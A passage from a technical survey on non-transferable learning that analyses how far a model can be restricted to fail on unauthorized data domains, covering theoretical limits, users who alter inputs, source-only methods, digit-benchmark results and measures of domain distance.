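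At δ = 1, the looser limit overstates what the owner can achieve because the full gap of 0.38 requires a much higher error on A. The cut-off for that gap is 0.5, halfway between the two means, and the model would be wrong on everything above it, which is 69% of B and 31% of A. Few owners would accept that much error on A. At δ = 3, the halfway point is 1.5 and the error on A is about 7%, so the two limits nearly agree.

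For other shapes, the looser limit can be exact. Let A be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and B between 0.38 and 1.38. The total variation distance is again 0.38, but 38% of B lies outside A's range. The owner can block all of that without affecting A, and can use the 5% allowance to block another 5% of B, for an error of 0.43. The bell curves at δ = 1 have the same total variation distance but a limit of 0.26. So how strong a restriction can be at a given α depends on more than the total variation distance. It also depends on whether B has inputs that are very rare in A, or only many inputs that are slightly more common in B than in A.

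The limit is also sensitive to α. At δ = 1, an owner who tolerates an error of 0.01 on A can reach an error of at most 0.09 on B, and one who tolerates 0.10 can reach at most 0.39.

The example extends to many dimensions, which model an image better than a single number does. If each of several independent measurements follows a bell curve and B shifts each mean by some number of standard deviations, the effective δ is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. If the 784 pixels of an MNIST image were independent and B shifted each by a tenth of a standard deviation, no single pixel would distinguish B well, but δ would be 2.8 and the model could be wrong on 88% of B. Real pixels are far from independent, so the figure is only illustrative, but it helps explain how two sets of images that look the same to a person can differ enough to allow a strong restriction.

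### What a limited hypothesis class takes away

The exact limit assumes that H contains every function. If H is smaller, the owner can choose only among the error sets that functions in H produce, so the highest achievable error on B stays the same or falls.

The fall can be large. In the bell-curve example with δ = 1, if the correct answer is "yes" for every number above 0, the ideal restricted model answers "yes" between 0 and 1.645 and "no" everywhere else. It is wrong on 5% of A and 26% of B. But if H contains only functions with a single cut-off, which answer "yes" above it and "no" below, the model can be wrong only between 0 and the cut-off, where A has a lot of its probability. With error on A still at 5%, the owner does best by moving the cut-off up to about 0.13, which makes the model wrong on only 3% of B. Allowing a second cut-off brings the error on B back to 26%.

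Zhang and colleagues give an example with a much larger distance. In A, a tenth of the inputs lie between −1 and 0, where the label is 1, and the rest lie between 0 and 1, where the label is −1. B reverses these proportions. The total variation distance is 0.8, but if every available function switches labels within 0.01 of the correct point, the gap in error between A and B is at most 0.008. If the switch can be anywhere, the owner can move it to −1, which gives an error of 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B, so the gap equals the total variation distance.

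Modern networks probably resemble the richer classes more than the poorer ones. Zhang and colleagues found that moving the weights of ordinarily trained classifiers a short way could significantly reduce accuracy on a new domain while keeping accuracy on the original domain high. Selective models therefore exist close to ordinary ones, at least for some pairs of domains. A lack of suitable functions may not be the main obstacle, though this result doesn't show that a network can reach the exact limit.

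### When some prohibited inputs look exactly like authorized ones

Many capabilities an owner might want to block have innocent uses. Someone planning a cyberattack and someone maintaining a website may both ask how a login page stores passwords. If their questions are the same, the model has to give both the same answer.

Suppose that 30% of prohibited inputs have exactly the same distribution as authorized ones, and that a detector can identify the remaining 70% perfectly. The model can be wrong on all of that 70%. On the other 30% it makes mistakes at the same rate as on A, which the owner has capped at 0.05. The highest error on B is

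0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715.

Neither better training nor a larger network can raise this figure. Dong and colleagues use the same kind of mixture to analyse privacy when an algorithm uses only a random sample of the records. A person whose record is not in the sample has perfect privacy, just as no detector can identify a prohibited input that could equally well be authorized.

If the remaining 70% are hard to recognise, the limit drops further. If those inputs are two standard deviations from A, as in the bell-curve example, the limit is 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.46. An error of 0.9 on B is possible only if no more than about 10.5% of prohibited inputs coincide with authorized ones, even with perfect detection of the rest.

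How much this matters depends on what the user needs. An average error of 0.715 means that the user gets correct answers to at least 28.5% of prohibited questions, but authorized users ask these questions too. The owner may have blocked what matters if the dangerous part of a task lies entirely in the rest, but the restriction has achieved little if the user can get by on the innocent-looking questions. The error rate doesn't distinguish between these cases because it weights every input by how often it occurs, not by how much harm the answer could do.

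### Wrong answers and random ones

To reach the exact limit, the model must answer every flagged input wrongly. If it guesses at random among K classes instead, some guesses will be right and the error on B will be lower. Guesses on wrongly flagged inputs from A will also sometimes be right, so the detector can have a false-alarm rate of αK/(K − 1) instead of α. This offsets a little of the drop in error on B.

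For digits, where K is 10, the difference between guessing and giving wrong answers is small. At δ = 3 and α = 0.05, guessing gives an error of 0.83 on B, and wrong answers give 0.91. In a yes-or-no task, guessing gives an error of only 0.48.

In a yes-or-no task, a model that guesses protects B better than one that is wrong on 91% of it, because a user can reverse the second model's answers and be right 91% of the time. With the guessing model, the user is right 52% of the time by accepting the answers and 48% by reversing them. The owner should therefore want an error of one half, and no higher.

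An owner could more easily reach an accuracy of one half on B by making the model wrong on exactly half of it. In the bell-curve example, this requires a separation of only 1.645, whereas random guessing requires almost perfect detection. However, the model would then be reliably wrong above the cut-off and right below it, a pattern that random guessing doesn't produce. A user with some labelled examples could find the cut-off and reverse only the answers above it.

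With ten classes, a wrong answer reveals much less. A user who knows an answer is wrong can rule out one digit and guess among the other nine, which succeeds 11% of the time instead of 10%. This holds only if the wrong answers follow no rule the user could reverse.

### Why separating features can't beat the limit

Non-transferable learning pushes the features of A and B apart inside the network, but the data processing inequality limits how separable this can make the two domains. In the form that Dong and colleagues give, applying the same procedure to draws from two distributions can never make them easier to tell apart, at any false-alarm rate. This holds even if the procedure is random or as complicated as a deep network.

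Any detector that works on the features can also be used on the inputs by running the feature extractor first. So if the best detector on raw images catches 26% of B at a false-alarm rate of 5%, no detector on the features can catch more at that rate. Zhao and colleagues use the same inequality to prove their lower limit on error.

Wang and colleagues link the MMD between features to how much information the features carry about the domain, but the MMD can rise without the domains becoming easier to tell apart. For the bell curves at δ = 1, the similarity function described earlier gives an MMD of 0.16 between the raw inputs. If a feature extractor turns every number below 0.5 into 0 and every other number into 100, the MMD rises to 0.29, because the features form two tight clusters and most of B is in the second one. But the features no longer distinguish an input of 0.6, which is common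 in both domains, from an input of 3, which almost certainly came from B. At an error of 0.05 on A, the highest possible error on B therefore falls from 0.26 to 0.11.

Separating the domains' features helps only if their inputs already differ. Feature training can make that difference easy for a small classifier to use, which helps when H is limited, but it can't create one, so an owner who sees the MMD grow during training still doesn't know whether the limit allows a restriction.

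### Several inputs from one user

A detector can do better when a user sends several inputs, all from the same domain. Dong and colleagues show that telling two bell curves apart from n independent draws at separation δ is exactly as easy as from a single draw at separation √n × δ. Nine inputs at δ = 1 are therefore as informative as one input at δ = 3, which raises the highest error on B from 0.26 to 0.91.

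To use this evidence, the model has to base its answers on earlier inputs as well as the current one. A digit reader that receives one image at a time can't do that, but a chatbot can use earlier messages in a conversation, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can check everything an account has sent.

Even then, the model can't reliably block the early answers. If it can use only the inputs it has received so far and must keep its error on A at 0.05 for every answer, its highest possible error on B is 0.26 for the first answer, 0.64 for the fourth and 0.91 for the ninth. The average over all nine is about 0.67. The restriction is the same as before for a user who needs only one answer or who opens a new account for each question.

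Bell curves are an unusually convenient case. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* shows that the combined effect of many weak pieces of evidence usually comes close to the bell-curve formula, although *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that exact results about combining trade-off functions are hard to obtain. Whatever the shape of the distributions, enough independent inputs will separate two domains almost perfectly if they differ at all.

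Independence is a strong assumption, though, and the limit depends heavily on it. If each prohibited input independently has a 30% chance of being indistinguishable from an authorized one, the chance that three in a row are indistinguishable is 2.7%. With perfect detection of the rest, the limit for the third answer is 0.974 instead of 0.715. But if 30% of prohibited users ask only questions that authorized users would ask, and in the same proportions, their histories never become distinguishable from those of authorized users, and the limit stays at 0.715.

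### When users can change their inputs

So far the user has submitted inputs from B unchanged, but real users can edit them first. Wang and colleagues' stamp, for example, takes almost no effort to remove. A user who knew about it could subtract 20 from the red value of the stamped pixels, leaving very nearly a plain digit, which the restricted network classifies accurately. This edit reduces the total variation distance between the two domains from at least 0.887 to close to zero.

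The distance between A and the transformed version of B therefore limits the restriction. If users can choose among several transformations that keep the information needed for the correct answer, the one that brings B closest to A sets the limit. This is compatible with the data processing inequality, which concerns a procedure applied to both domains, because the user changes only B and can pick a change that makes it more like A.

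The effect is easy to calculate for bell curves if users can move each input by at most a fixed amount without changing its correct answer. With δ = 3 and moves of up to 2, users do best by moving every input two units towards A. This leaves a separation of 1, so the highest error on B falls from 0.91 to 0.26.

Work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, provides a general theory of this. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) finds the lowest error that any classifier can have when an adversary may alter each example within set limits. It pairs examples from the two classes to minimize the share of pairs whose members the allowed alterations can't make identical. The smaller this minimum share, the harder the classes are to tell apart. If no alterations are allowed, it equals the total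 variation distance.

Bhagoji and colleagues' adversary can alter examples from both classes, whereas only users of B have a reason to disguise their inputs from a restricted model. If only inputs from B can change, a pair has zero transport cost when the user can turn the input from B into the input from A, and the pairing with the lowest total cost gives the largest selectivity gap. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) derives the best pairings for one-dimensional normal, uniform and triangular distributions, in the original setting where both classes can change. For a classifier from a limited class, Bhagoji and colleagues obtain only a lower bound on error, so a limited detector's selectivity gap may be smaller than the lowest total cost but can't exceed it.

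These results assume small changes, but a user who wants to get past a restriction has no reason to keep the changes small as long as the answers remain useful. Model reprogramming reuses a fixed model on a new task by learning how to transform its inputs and outputs. *Model Reprogramming* (2022) describes a bound proved by Yang, Tsai and Chen. Under mild assumptions, the error on the new task is at most the model's error on its original task plus a term that grows with the distance between the model's internal representations of the original data and the transformed new data. This is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The bound is a problem for an owner who wants to block the new task, because a user who finds a transformation that makes the distance small is guaranteed answers nearly as accurate as those the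 model gives on its original task.

Users can look for one without seeing inside the model. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (2026) analyses users who can send inputs to a classifier and receive only its output label. They use labelled examples of their own task to learn two functions. The first transforms each input before it goes into the model, and the second translates the model's label into an answer. Reversing "yes" and "no" is the simplest example of the second. Users can try many pairs of functions and keep the pair that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples.

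The question only makes sense if the transformations are limited in some way. A transformation that could read a photographed 7 and draw a clean handwritten 7 would get the right answer from the restricted network, but the user wouldn't need the network, because the transformation would already have identified the digit. A transformation threatens a restriction when it is much easier to find or carry out than the task itself. Subtracting a stamp meets this condition, and turning a street photograph into pale strokes on a dark background may too, since it takes some image processing but no knowledge of which digit is which.

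## Can a model block domains it was never shown?

Owners often can't list in advance every use they want to prevent. In the source-only setting, the owner has data only from A and wants the model to fail on everything else. The limit for users who only query the model still holds for each possible B. But the owner now has to choose a single set of mistakes that works against every B at once, without having seen any of them.

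### The margin around A

Assume again that all the domains share one labelling function. The selectivity gap can then be no larger than the total variation distance between A and B, so if that distance is at most r,

error on B ≤ error on A + r ≤ α + r.

An owner who wants an error of at least τ on B therefore needs r to be at least τ − α. Every domain closer to A than τ − α stays usable, meaning the model's error there is below τ, whatever the training method. For digits, with α at 0.05 and τ at 0.9 (chance level), r must be at least 0.85. An owner who would settle for an error of 0.5 needs an r of at least 0.45.

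Some domains inside the margin are less worrying than others because the model can still fail on all their unauthorized data. If 80% of a user's images are handwritten digits from A and 20% are photographs, the distance from A is at most 0.2, and the error can't exceed 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.24, even if the model is wrong on every photograph. The average error is low only because most of the user's images are authorized.

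The owner also can't count on blocking every domain outside the margin. Suppose that 100 writers contributed equally to A and no two ever produce the same image. One writer's digits, taken as a domain, are at a distance of 0.99 from A. An owner who knew which writer to block could make the model misclassify all of that writer's digits and add at most 0.01 to the error on A. But the error on A is the average of the errors on the 100 writers, so if α is 0.05, the owner can completely block at most five of them.

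Therefore, no model can fail on everything outside the margin. At most, a source-only restriction can block every domain made up of inputs that A almost never produces. A model that is wrong wherever A has almost no probability would block all of these, but the owner has to work out where that is from a finite sample.

### What a tight boundary costs authorized users

Authorized data change over time. A model might have an error of 0.05 on A and guess at random, with an error of 0.9, on any image that A would never produce. If an office replaces one of its five scanners and all the new scanner's images fall outside A, the office's error rises to 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22. An ordinary network would probably have read the new scans about as well as the old ones.

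The inequality above also limits the harm from drift, but it offers little protection, because changes that people barely notice can be large in total variation. The faint stamp from the earlier experiment puts the stamped digits at a total variation distance of at least 0.887 from the plain ones, and a new scanner could easily shift colours by as much as the stamp does. Because such small visible changes can be large in total variation, owners can block domains that look alike, but authorized users can also lose accuracy without seeing any change in their images.

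The damage also appears in practice. Hong and colleagues report that two methods, the original non-transferable learning and a later one called CUTI-domain, significantly impair a model's performance on slightly perturbed authorized data. In *Say No to Freeloader*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) accept that blocking unknown domains makes the model somewhat less useful in general, and leave the trade-off to future work.

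Better training can't fully resolve this, because distance from A doesn't distinguish harmless drift from prohibited use. A new scanner and a street camera may both produce images that A doesn't contain. To allow the scanner and block the camera, the owner has to know something about the direction in which each one's images differ from A.

### Manufacturing neighbours

Wang and colleagues generate substitutes for the missing B. They first train a generator, a network that produces an image from random noise and a digit label. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real images from generated ones and to identify the digit in each. The two train against each other until the generated images resemble A and show the requested digits.

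They then freeze the discriminator and train the generator to move away from A. The objective rewards a larger MMD between the discriminator's features for real and generated images, up to a cap, and penalizes images whose digit the discriminator can no longer classify. Without that penalty, the images could drift into noise, and a model trained to fail on noise would learn nothing about other people's digits. They repeat this with caps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to produce neighbours at five distances from A.

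Gradient descent would otherwise move away from A in much the same direction each time. To vary the direction, the method divides the generator into four parts and freezes the first part for one direction, the first two for the next, and so on. If this description is taken literally, the fourth direction freezes the whole generator and changes nothing, so there may be only three useful directions. The images from every distance and direction together serve as B, and training continues as if B were known.

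These distances can't be compared with the margin because they are MMD values computed on one network's features, and a small MMD there can occur with almost any total variation distance between the images themselves.

The more obvious weakness is coverage. The *Appendix of Domain Specified Optimization*, which accompanies a competing method, objects that a generator produces a few directions at a few distances, while there are infinitely many distributions near A, so the training misses most of them. This is right, but the hope is that failure will spread from the neighbours in the training set to domains outside it, and how far it spreads has to be measured.

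Other methods produce the neighbours differently. *Say No to Freeloader* adds images with random styles, made by replacing the average and spread of an image's features with noisy values. H-NTL, which Hong and colleagues describe, blurs, sharpens or partly inverts the brightness of real images from A and treats the results as B. This takes little compute and covers many styles, but it also trains the model to fail on blurred authorized images, which is a problem if some authorized users have poor cameras.

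### Domain-specified optimization

Wang, Chi and colleagues, in *Domain Specified Optimization for Deployment Authorization* (2023), don't use a generator. They consider a ball around A containing every distribution within a set distance of it, and try to make the model accurate on A and inaccurate on everything else in the ball. They ignore domains outside the ball, reasoning that a model trained on A will do poorly there anyway.

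Each training step uses two batches of 32 images from A. The network trains normally on the first batch. To simulate a nearby domain, the method gives some images in the second batch more weight than others, within a limit set by the ball's radius, and trains the network to give wrong answers on the weighted batch. The wrong answer is the correct label plus one, although random wrong labels also worked in tests on two collections of object images. When the weights are nearly equal, the second batch is just a sample of A, so a scaling factor shrinks this part of the loss towards zero.

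The weights are meant to pick out the domain in the ball where the restriction works worst. The paper's formula favours images on which the network is furthest from giving the wrong answer, which tend to be the ones it classifies most confidently. The algorithm in the *Appendix of Domain Specified Optimization* instead computes the weights from the loss on the correct labels, which favours the images that are hardest for the network. These choices are nearly opposite, and the second seems more likely to prepare a model for unfamiliar images.

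A model can't literally fail everywhere except at the centre. Its error differs by at most r between domains a total variation distance of r apart, so a model that is accurate on A is also fairly accurate on A's closest neighbours. The radius used in the experiments lets the weights concentrate on about eight of the 32 images, which corresponds to a distance of roughly 0.76. A model with an error of 0.05 on A would need a distance of at least 0.85 to reach the chance error of 0.9 on a ten-class domain, so it can't reach chance level on any such domain in the ball.

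The ball also contains only A's own images in different proportions, so if A is handwriting, it contains no photographs of house numbers. Wang, Chi and colleagues prove a guarantee for domains outside the ball, but it assumes that those domains contain the same inputs as A. They chose this kind of ball because it is easy to compute with, and they note that a Wasserstein ball could include new inputs but is hard to optimize over. If the method blocks photographs, it must be because learning to answer wrongly on some authorized images also makes the model answer wrongly on unfamiliar ones, which could happen but isn't something the theory predicts.

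The reason for ignoring far domains is doubtful too. Images of digits on plain backgrounds are easy to tell from those on varied backgrounds, so MNIST and MNIST-M are probably far apart in total variation, yet an ordinary network trained on MNIST-M classified MNIST digits with 97.0% accuracy. In practice, Wang, Chi and colleagues call a domain close when an ordinary model does well on it. In their example, a model trained on the VOC2007 photographs scored 91% on one other collection and 51% on another, and they regard only the first as needing a block. Chance level with five categories is 20%, so a score of 51% still shows considerable transfer to the second.

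They acknowledge that their method can't yet make a model trained on MNIST fail on USPS (digits scanned from envelopes) but still work on SVHN. To do this, an owner would need to give the method some information about both USPS and SVHN.

### What happened on digits

Wang and colleagues found that failure on a few artificial domains spread to real domains that were not used in training. They trained with their generated neighbours on each of five collections of digits in turn and tested on the other four. Average accuracy on the unseen collections fell from 54% to 13%, and sixteen of the twenty results were below 15%. Accuracy on A fell by no more than 2.2 points.

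The largest exception was a network trained on synthetic digits (computer-made digits on noisy backgrounds). It scored 60.4% on MNIST with ordinary training and still scored 39.2% with the restriction. Three other pairs stayed at about 20%.

The method did much worse when Wang, Chi and colleagues ran it for comparison with their own. Over the same twenty pairs, it lowered average accuracy from 64% to 47%, while theirs lowered it to 40%. The table gives accuracy for networks trained on synthetic digits.

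| Tested on | Original run: ordinary | Original run: neighbours | Rerun: ordinary | Rerun: neighbours | Rerun: domain-specified optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.4% | 39.2% | 88% | 84% | 68% |
| USPS | 74.6% | 9.5% | 83% | 81% | 69% |
| SVHN | 37.8% | 11.4% | 85% | 86% | 61% |
| MNIST-M | 35.0% | 20.7% | 66% | 56% | 40% |

It isn't clear why the runs differ so much. The original networks trained on 8,000 images each, while the rerun seems to have used the full training sets. That would explain the rerun's better ordinary transfer but not its weaker block. The *Appendix of Domain Specified Optimization* also states that the original training data carried a stamp by default and that the rerun left it out, though Wang and colleagues describe stamps only in their ownership and authorization experiments. In *Say No to Freeloader*, a third group got results much closer to the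 original. The generated neighbours lowered accuracy on unseen digit collections by 51 points on average, and the paper's own method lowered it by 55.

Even so, domain-specified optimization is not a strong block. Wang, Chi and colleagues report success on 15 of 16 selected tasks, compared with 4 for the generated neighbours, but they count a task as a success if accuracy falls below 70%. A model that reads digits correctly two times out of three would therefore count as blocked, though it is still useful to many people.

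Blocking unknown domains also left models more exposed to users who alter their inputs. *Say No to Freeloader* tested restricted models on images translated between domains by CycleGAN, a network that redraws images from one collection in the style of another. Models restricted with generated neighbours averaged 24% accuracy on the translated images, against 16% for models trained with the real B. Both figures are low for images that are supposed to resemble A, and the averages don't show whether the translation spoiled the content or the models rejected imperfect imitations.

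### Making the boundary visible with a stamp

Applicability authorization counts only stamped images as A, which gives the owner a boundary to enforce. The generated neighbours in B come both with and without the stamp, so the stamp alone should not be enough to get good answers. With MNIST as the authorized collection, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy of 98.5% on stamped MNIST, 11.6% on unstamped MNIST, and 13.0% on average over all nine unauthorized combinations of collection and stamp. Averaged over all five choices of authorized collection, accuracy on the unauthorized combinations was also about 13%.

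The worst leak came from the network authorized for stamped MNIST-M, which scored 42.7% on stamped MNIST but 9.5% on MNIST without the stamp. A user could therefore raise its accuracy by 33 percentage points just by adding the stamp. Similarly, a network authorized for stamped CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of objects, scored 42.3% on stamped images from STL10, a similar collection, and 13.5% on unstamped ones. These networks seem to have partly learned to answer whenever the stamp is present, even on unauthorized kinds of images.

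Stamping prohibited images usually gained much less than this. Accuracy was below 20% in eighteen of the twenty tests on stamped digits from other collections. But the stamp does not protect against someone who knows how to make it and has unstamped images from the owner's collection, because stamping those images turns them into authorized inputs. Wang and colleagues did not try to make the stamp hard to forge.

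### Does the margin explain the leaks?

The margin doesn't explain the 39.2% on MNIST, because synthetic digits and MNIST are far enough apart. When Wang and colleagues trained against MNIST directly, the network scored 96.1% on synthetic digits and 10.7% on MNIST, so the total variation distance between the two must be at least 0.85. A model that blocks MNIST almost completely therefore exists, but the source-only training did not produce it.

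USPS and MNIST both contain handwritten digits on plain backgrounds, and the ordinary network did better on USPS. Yet the same restricted network fell to 9.5% on USPS and kept 39.2% on MNIST. If closeness to A explained the leaks, two such similar collections would be unlikely to differ this much. More likely, the generated neighbours happened to include something that taught the network to fail on USPS but nothing that taught it to fail on MNIST. Adding a few plain-background neighbours and retraining would test this.

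Across all twenty pairs in the original run, a network's ordinary accuracy on an unseen collection has almost no correlation with its accuracy after the restriction. In the rerun the correlation is 0.77, but the restriction often changed accuracy very little, which by itself makes the two accuracies correlate. The higher correlation is therefore not good evidence that domains with more natural transfer are harder to block.

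Missing neighbours don't explain every leak. The network authorized for stamped synthetic digits still classified 33.7% of unstamped ones correctly, even though B included those images during training. The margin isn't responsible either, because in the ownership experiment, which reversed the roles of stamped and unstamped images, the network scored 96.5% on one kind and 11.6% on the other. The cap in the training objective may be the cause. It applies to the average loss over B, and the loss on a single image has no upper limit, so very confident mistakes on the generated neighbours could push the average to the cap while the network still classified some of the unstamped digits correctly.

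## Which measure of distance between domains fits the question?

When users can only query the model, the exact limit on a restriction depends on how well the best possible detector can tell A from B. Researchers can't measure this by counting how often each image appears, because two samples of photographs have no images in common, so every pair of domains would appear to be at the maximum distance. They use several substitutes, most of them developed to help transfer rather than block it.

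### The error of a trained detector

The most direct substitute is to train a domain detector and count its mistakes. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure. They label inputs from A with 0 and inputs from B with 1, and split the mixture in half at random. They then train linear classifiers on one half, with a wide range of settings, and measure the errors on the other half. The lowest error, ε, gives the proxy A-distance:

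proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2ε)

(The A in the name refers to a collection of sets, not to the authorized domain.) The value is 0 for a detector that does no better than guessing and 2 for a perfect one.

With equal numbers of inputs from each domain, ε is the average of the detector's false-alarm rate and the share of B that it misses, so 1 − 2ε is its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. The total variation distance is the largest value of this difference over all detectors. Half the proxy A-distance is therefore a lower bound on the total variation distance, apart from sampling error. The HΔH-divergence has the same form but allows only detectors that flag an input when two functions from H disagree about it.

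A lower bound on the distance between two domains can show that they are different enough for a restriction, but it can't show that they are too similar, because a better classifier might tell them apart. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, note that finding the best classifier exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

The lower bound on the distance between two domains can depend heavily on the detector. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a 160-million-parameter network to tell GPT-4o's answers from DeepSeek-V3's. Its error rate was 48.7%, barely better than guessing, which implies a lower bound of 0.03 on total variation distance. A detector built on an 8-billion-parameter language model had an error rate of 30%, which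 raises the bound to 0.40. An owner who tried only the smaller network would have wrongly concluded that the two sets of answers were nearly identical.

The proxy A-distance also reduces the detector's performance to one number, which, as the earlier uniform and bell-curve examples showed, doesn't determine the limit at a given error on A. The owner can get a better measure from the same detector by setting its threshold to flag 5% of fresh inputs from A, then counting the share of B that it flags. The best possible detector would flag at least as much of B, so this share is a lower estimate of the highest error on B, apart from sampling error.

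This measure fits the question most closely. It still doesn't use the labels, so it can't show whether the two domains require different answers. It also doesn't show whether H contains a function that combines the detector with a good model for the task.

### Why MMD on learned features misleads

Maximum mean discrepancy needs no training and is quick to compute from samples, but its value depends on the units of the features when the similarity function is exp(−‖z − z′‖²).

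For the two bell curves one standard deviation apart, multiplying every number in both domains by the same factor can't make the domains easier or harder to tell apart, because anyone could divide by the factor again. The table shows what this does to the measures.

| Numbers multiplied by | Proxy A-distance (best detector) | MMD | Wasserstein distance | Highest error on B at 0.05 on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
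| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.019 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.162 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.022 | 10 | 0.26 |

MMD rises more than eightfold between the first row and the second, then falls almost as far. It is near zero when the numbers are very close together, because all pairs look similar, and also when they are very far apart, because hardly any pair looks similar, even within a domain. The second problem can be severe for features with hundreds of dimensions. If the features of two typical sentences from the same domain are at a squared distance of 20, their similarity is about two billionths.

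This affects the tenfold increase in MMD that Zeng and Lu report. They used this similarity function on BERT's features and treated the increase as an approximate measure of how much the divergence between the domains grew. When features are close together, MMD grows roughly with the square of their scale, so multiplying them by a little over three is enough to raise it tenfold. Dividing the final classifier's weights by the same factor would then keep the model's answer to every input the same.

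Zeng and Lu's model changed its answers, so its features can't have only been rescaled. But we can't tell from the figure of ten how much is due to a change of scale, to tighter clusters, or to domains becoming easier for a small classifier to distinguish. Comparing the error of a freshly trained detector before and after would be much more informative. Setting the width of the similarity function from the typical distance between features would also remove the dependence on scale, though the result would still depend on how tightly the features cluster.

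MMD can still be useful as a training signal. When Zeng and Lu removed it from their objective, average accuracy on B rose from 35.3% to 43.1%, where chance is 33.3%. When they removed only their domain classifier, accuracy on B barely changed, at 35.5%, but accuracy on A fell from 77.4% to 74.0%. They suggest that MMD pushes the domains apart on average without drawing a clear boundary between them, and that the classifier is better at drawing one.

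### Optimal transport and the cost of moving inputs

To estimate the Wasserstein distance from two samples, researchers pair inputs from one sample with inputs from the other so that the average distance between paired inputs is as small as possible. Optimal transport is the general form of this method, and it can minimize a quantity other than distance.

In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) use this approach to compare data from different countries. They turn each image or caption into a list of features with a pretrained network, and the cost of matching two items depends on the angle between their lists. They speed up the computation with an approximation called the Sinkhorn divergence. For numerical stability, they also divide all the costs for a pair of countries by the largest one. This removes the effect of units, but it makes scores harder to compare across pairs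 of countries, because each pair is scaled by its own largest cost.

The Wasserstein distance depends on how much probability has to move and how far, while the total variation distance depends only on how much. Wang and colleagues' faint stamp moves every image only a short distance, so the Wasserstein distance between plain and stamped digits is small, but the total variation distance is at least 0.887. Conversely, if B matches A except that 1% of its inputs lie 1,000 units away, the Wasserstein distance is about 10, but no restriction can achieve a selectivity gap above 0.01.

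The Wasserstein distance is therefore the wrong measure for users who submit their inputs unchanged, but it becomes useful when users can edit them. Suppose the distance is 2 and users can move any input by up to 10 without changing its correct answer. When inputs from A and B are paired to minimize the average distance, that average is 2, so at most a fifth of the pairs can be more than 10 apart. Users could turn the other four-fifths of B into inputs from A, so the selectivity gap could be at most 0.2. This argument works only if the distance between two inputs measures how hard it is for a user to turn one into the other, which a distance computed from a network's features may not do.

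### Ordinary transfer accuracy

Another option is to train a model on A without any restriction and test it on B. This needs labelled examples of B, and the score depends on how hard the task is on B as well as on how similar the domains are. In Zeng and Lu's experiments, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A model trained on articles from the magazine *Slate* scored 73.8% on *Slate* and 80.1% on government documents, because the government documents were easier.

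*OT on the Map* corrects for difficulty by comparing the transferred model with one trained on B itself:

relative change = (accuracy on B of the model trained on A − accuracy on B of the model trained on B) ÷ accuracy on B of the model trained on B

A model trained on government documents scored 81.0% on them, so the relative change for the *Slate* model is about −1%. By this measure the two genres are almost the same.

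But ordinary transfer can be nearly perfect between domains that are different enough to allow a strong restriction. A model that Zeng and Lu trained on travel writing scored 80.4% on government documents. After non-transferable learning, it scored 78.9% on travel writing and 34.6% on government documents. If the two genres share a labelling function, this 44-point gap means that the total variation distance between them is at least 0.44.

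A large drop in accuracy from A to B gives a lower bound on the total variation distance, because the set of examples an ordinary model gets wrong is one of the sets an owner could choose. A small drop is compatible with any distance. Two domains can share all the features that ordinary training uses for the task and still differ in spelling, layout or image quality, and a restriction can use any of those differences.

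In an example from Ganin and colleagues, a linear classifier had to identify four- and five-star Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Replacing the original data with features from a method that learns to reconstruct reviews from noisy copies raised the classifier's average accuracy on a new type of product from 76% to 80%, even though the proxy A-distance between product types also rose. Ganin and colleagues remark that this seems to contradict the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, but the two can be consistent because the bound also includes the joint error λ. The new features may have made it easier for one classifier to do well on both types of product while also making the types easier to tell apart.

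### Which dataset did this image come from?

In 2011, Torralba and Efros wanted to find out whether image collections were fair samples of the visual world. In a test called "Name That Dataset", they trained a classifier to identify which of twelve collections a picture came from, and it did much better than chance. An owner could use the same kind of classifier to detect which domain an input comes from.

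Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated it with much larger and more varied collections. YFCC contains photographs from Flickr, while CC and DataComp contain images from across the web. After training on a million images from each, a network identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for guessing. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. In a user study, twenty experts averaged 45.4%. As a control, they split a single collection into several artificial "datasets". The network could tell these apart only by memorising individual images, and adding more images soon made this impossible. The accuracy on the real collections therefore reflects actual differences between them.

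Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that those differences have little to do with what the pictures show. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them all to the same size leaves faint traces. They gave their trained networks 1,000 artificial textures that depicted nothing, each 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. In another test, networks that saw only what was left after subtracting a resized copy from each image identified the source with 88–89% accuracy, higher than with the images themselves. These leftovers still contain fine detail such as the edges of objects, so the textures are clearer evidence.

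To compare content, Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images into three clusters using features from DINOv2, a network trained to give altered copies of an image similar features. The clusters matched the collections for only 47% of images. This probably understates how much the collections differ, because clustering finds the most prominent groups, which may be subjects such as animals and buildings rather than the collections. A linear classifier trained on the same features identified the source with 66.9% accuracy, though part of that may come from remaining traces of resizing.

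Traces of resizing would be enough for a restriction if users left their images alone, but these traces are easy to disturb. When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to half the usual width and height and then enlarged it again, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. An owner should therefore measure detection after edits that users could easily make.

### Which dataset did this text come from?

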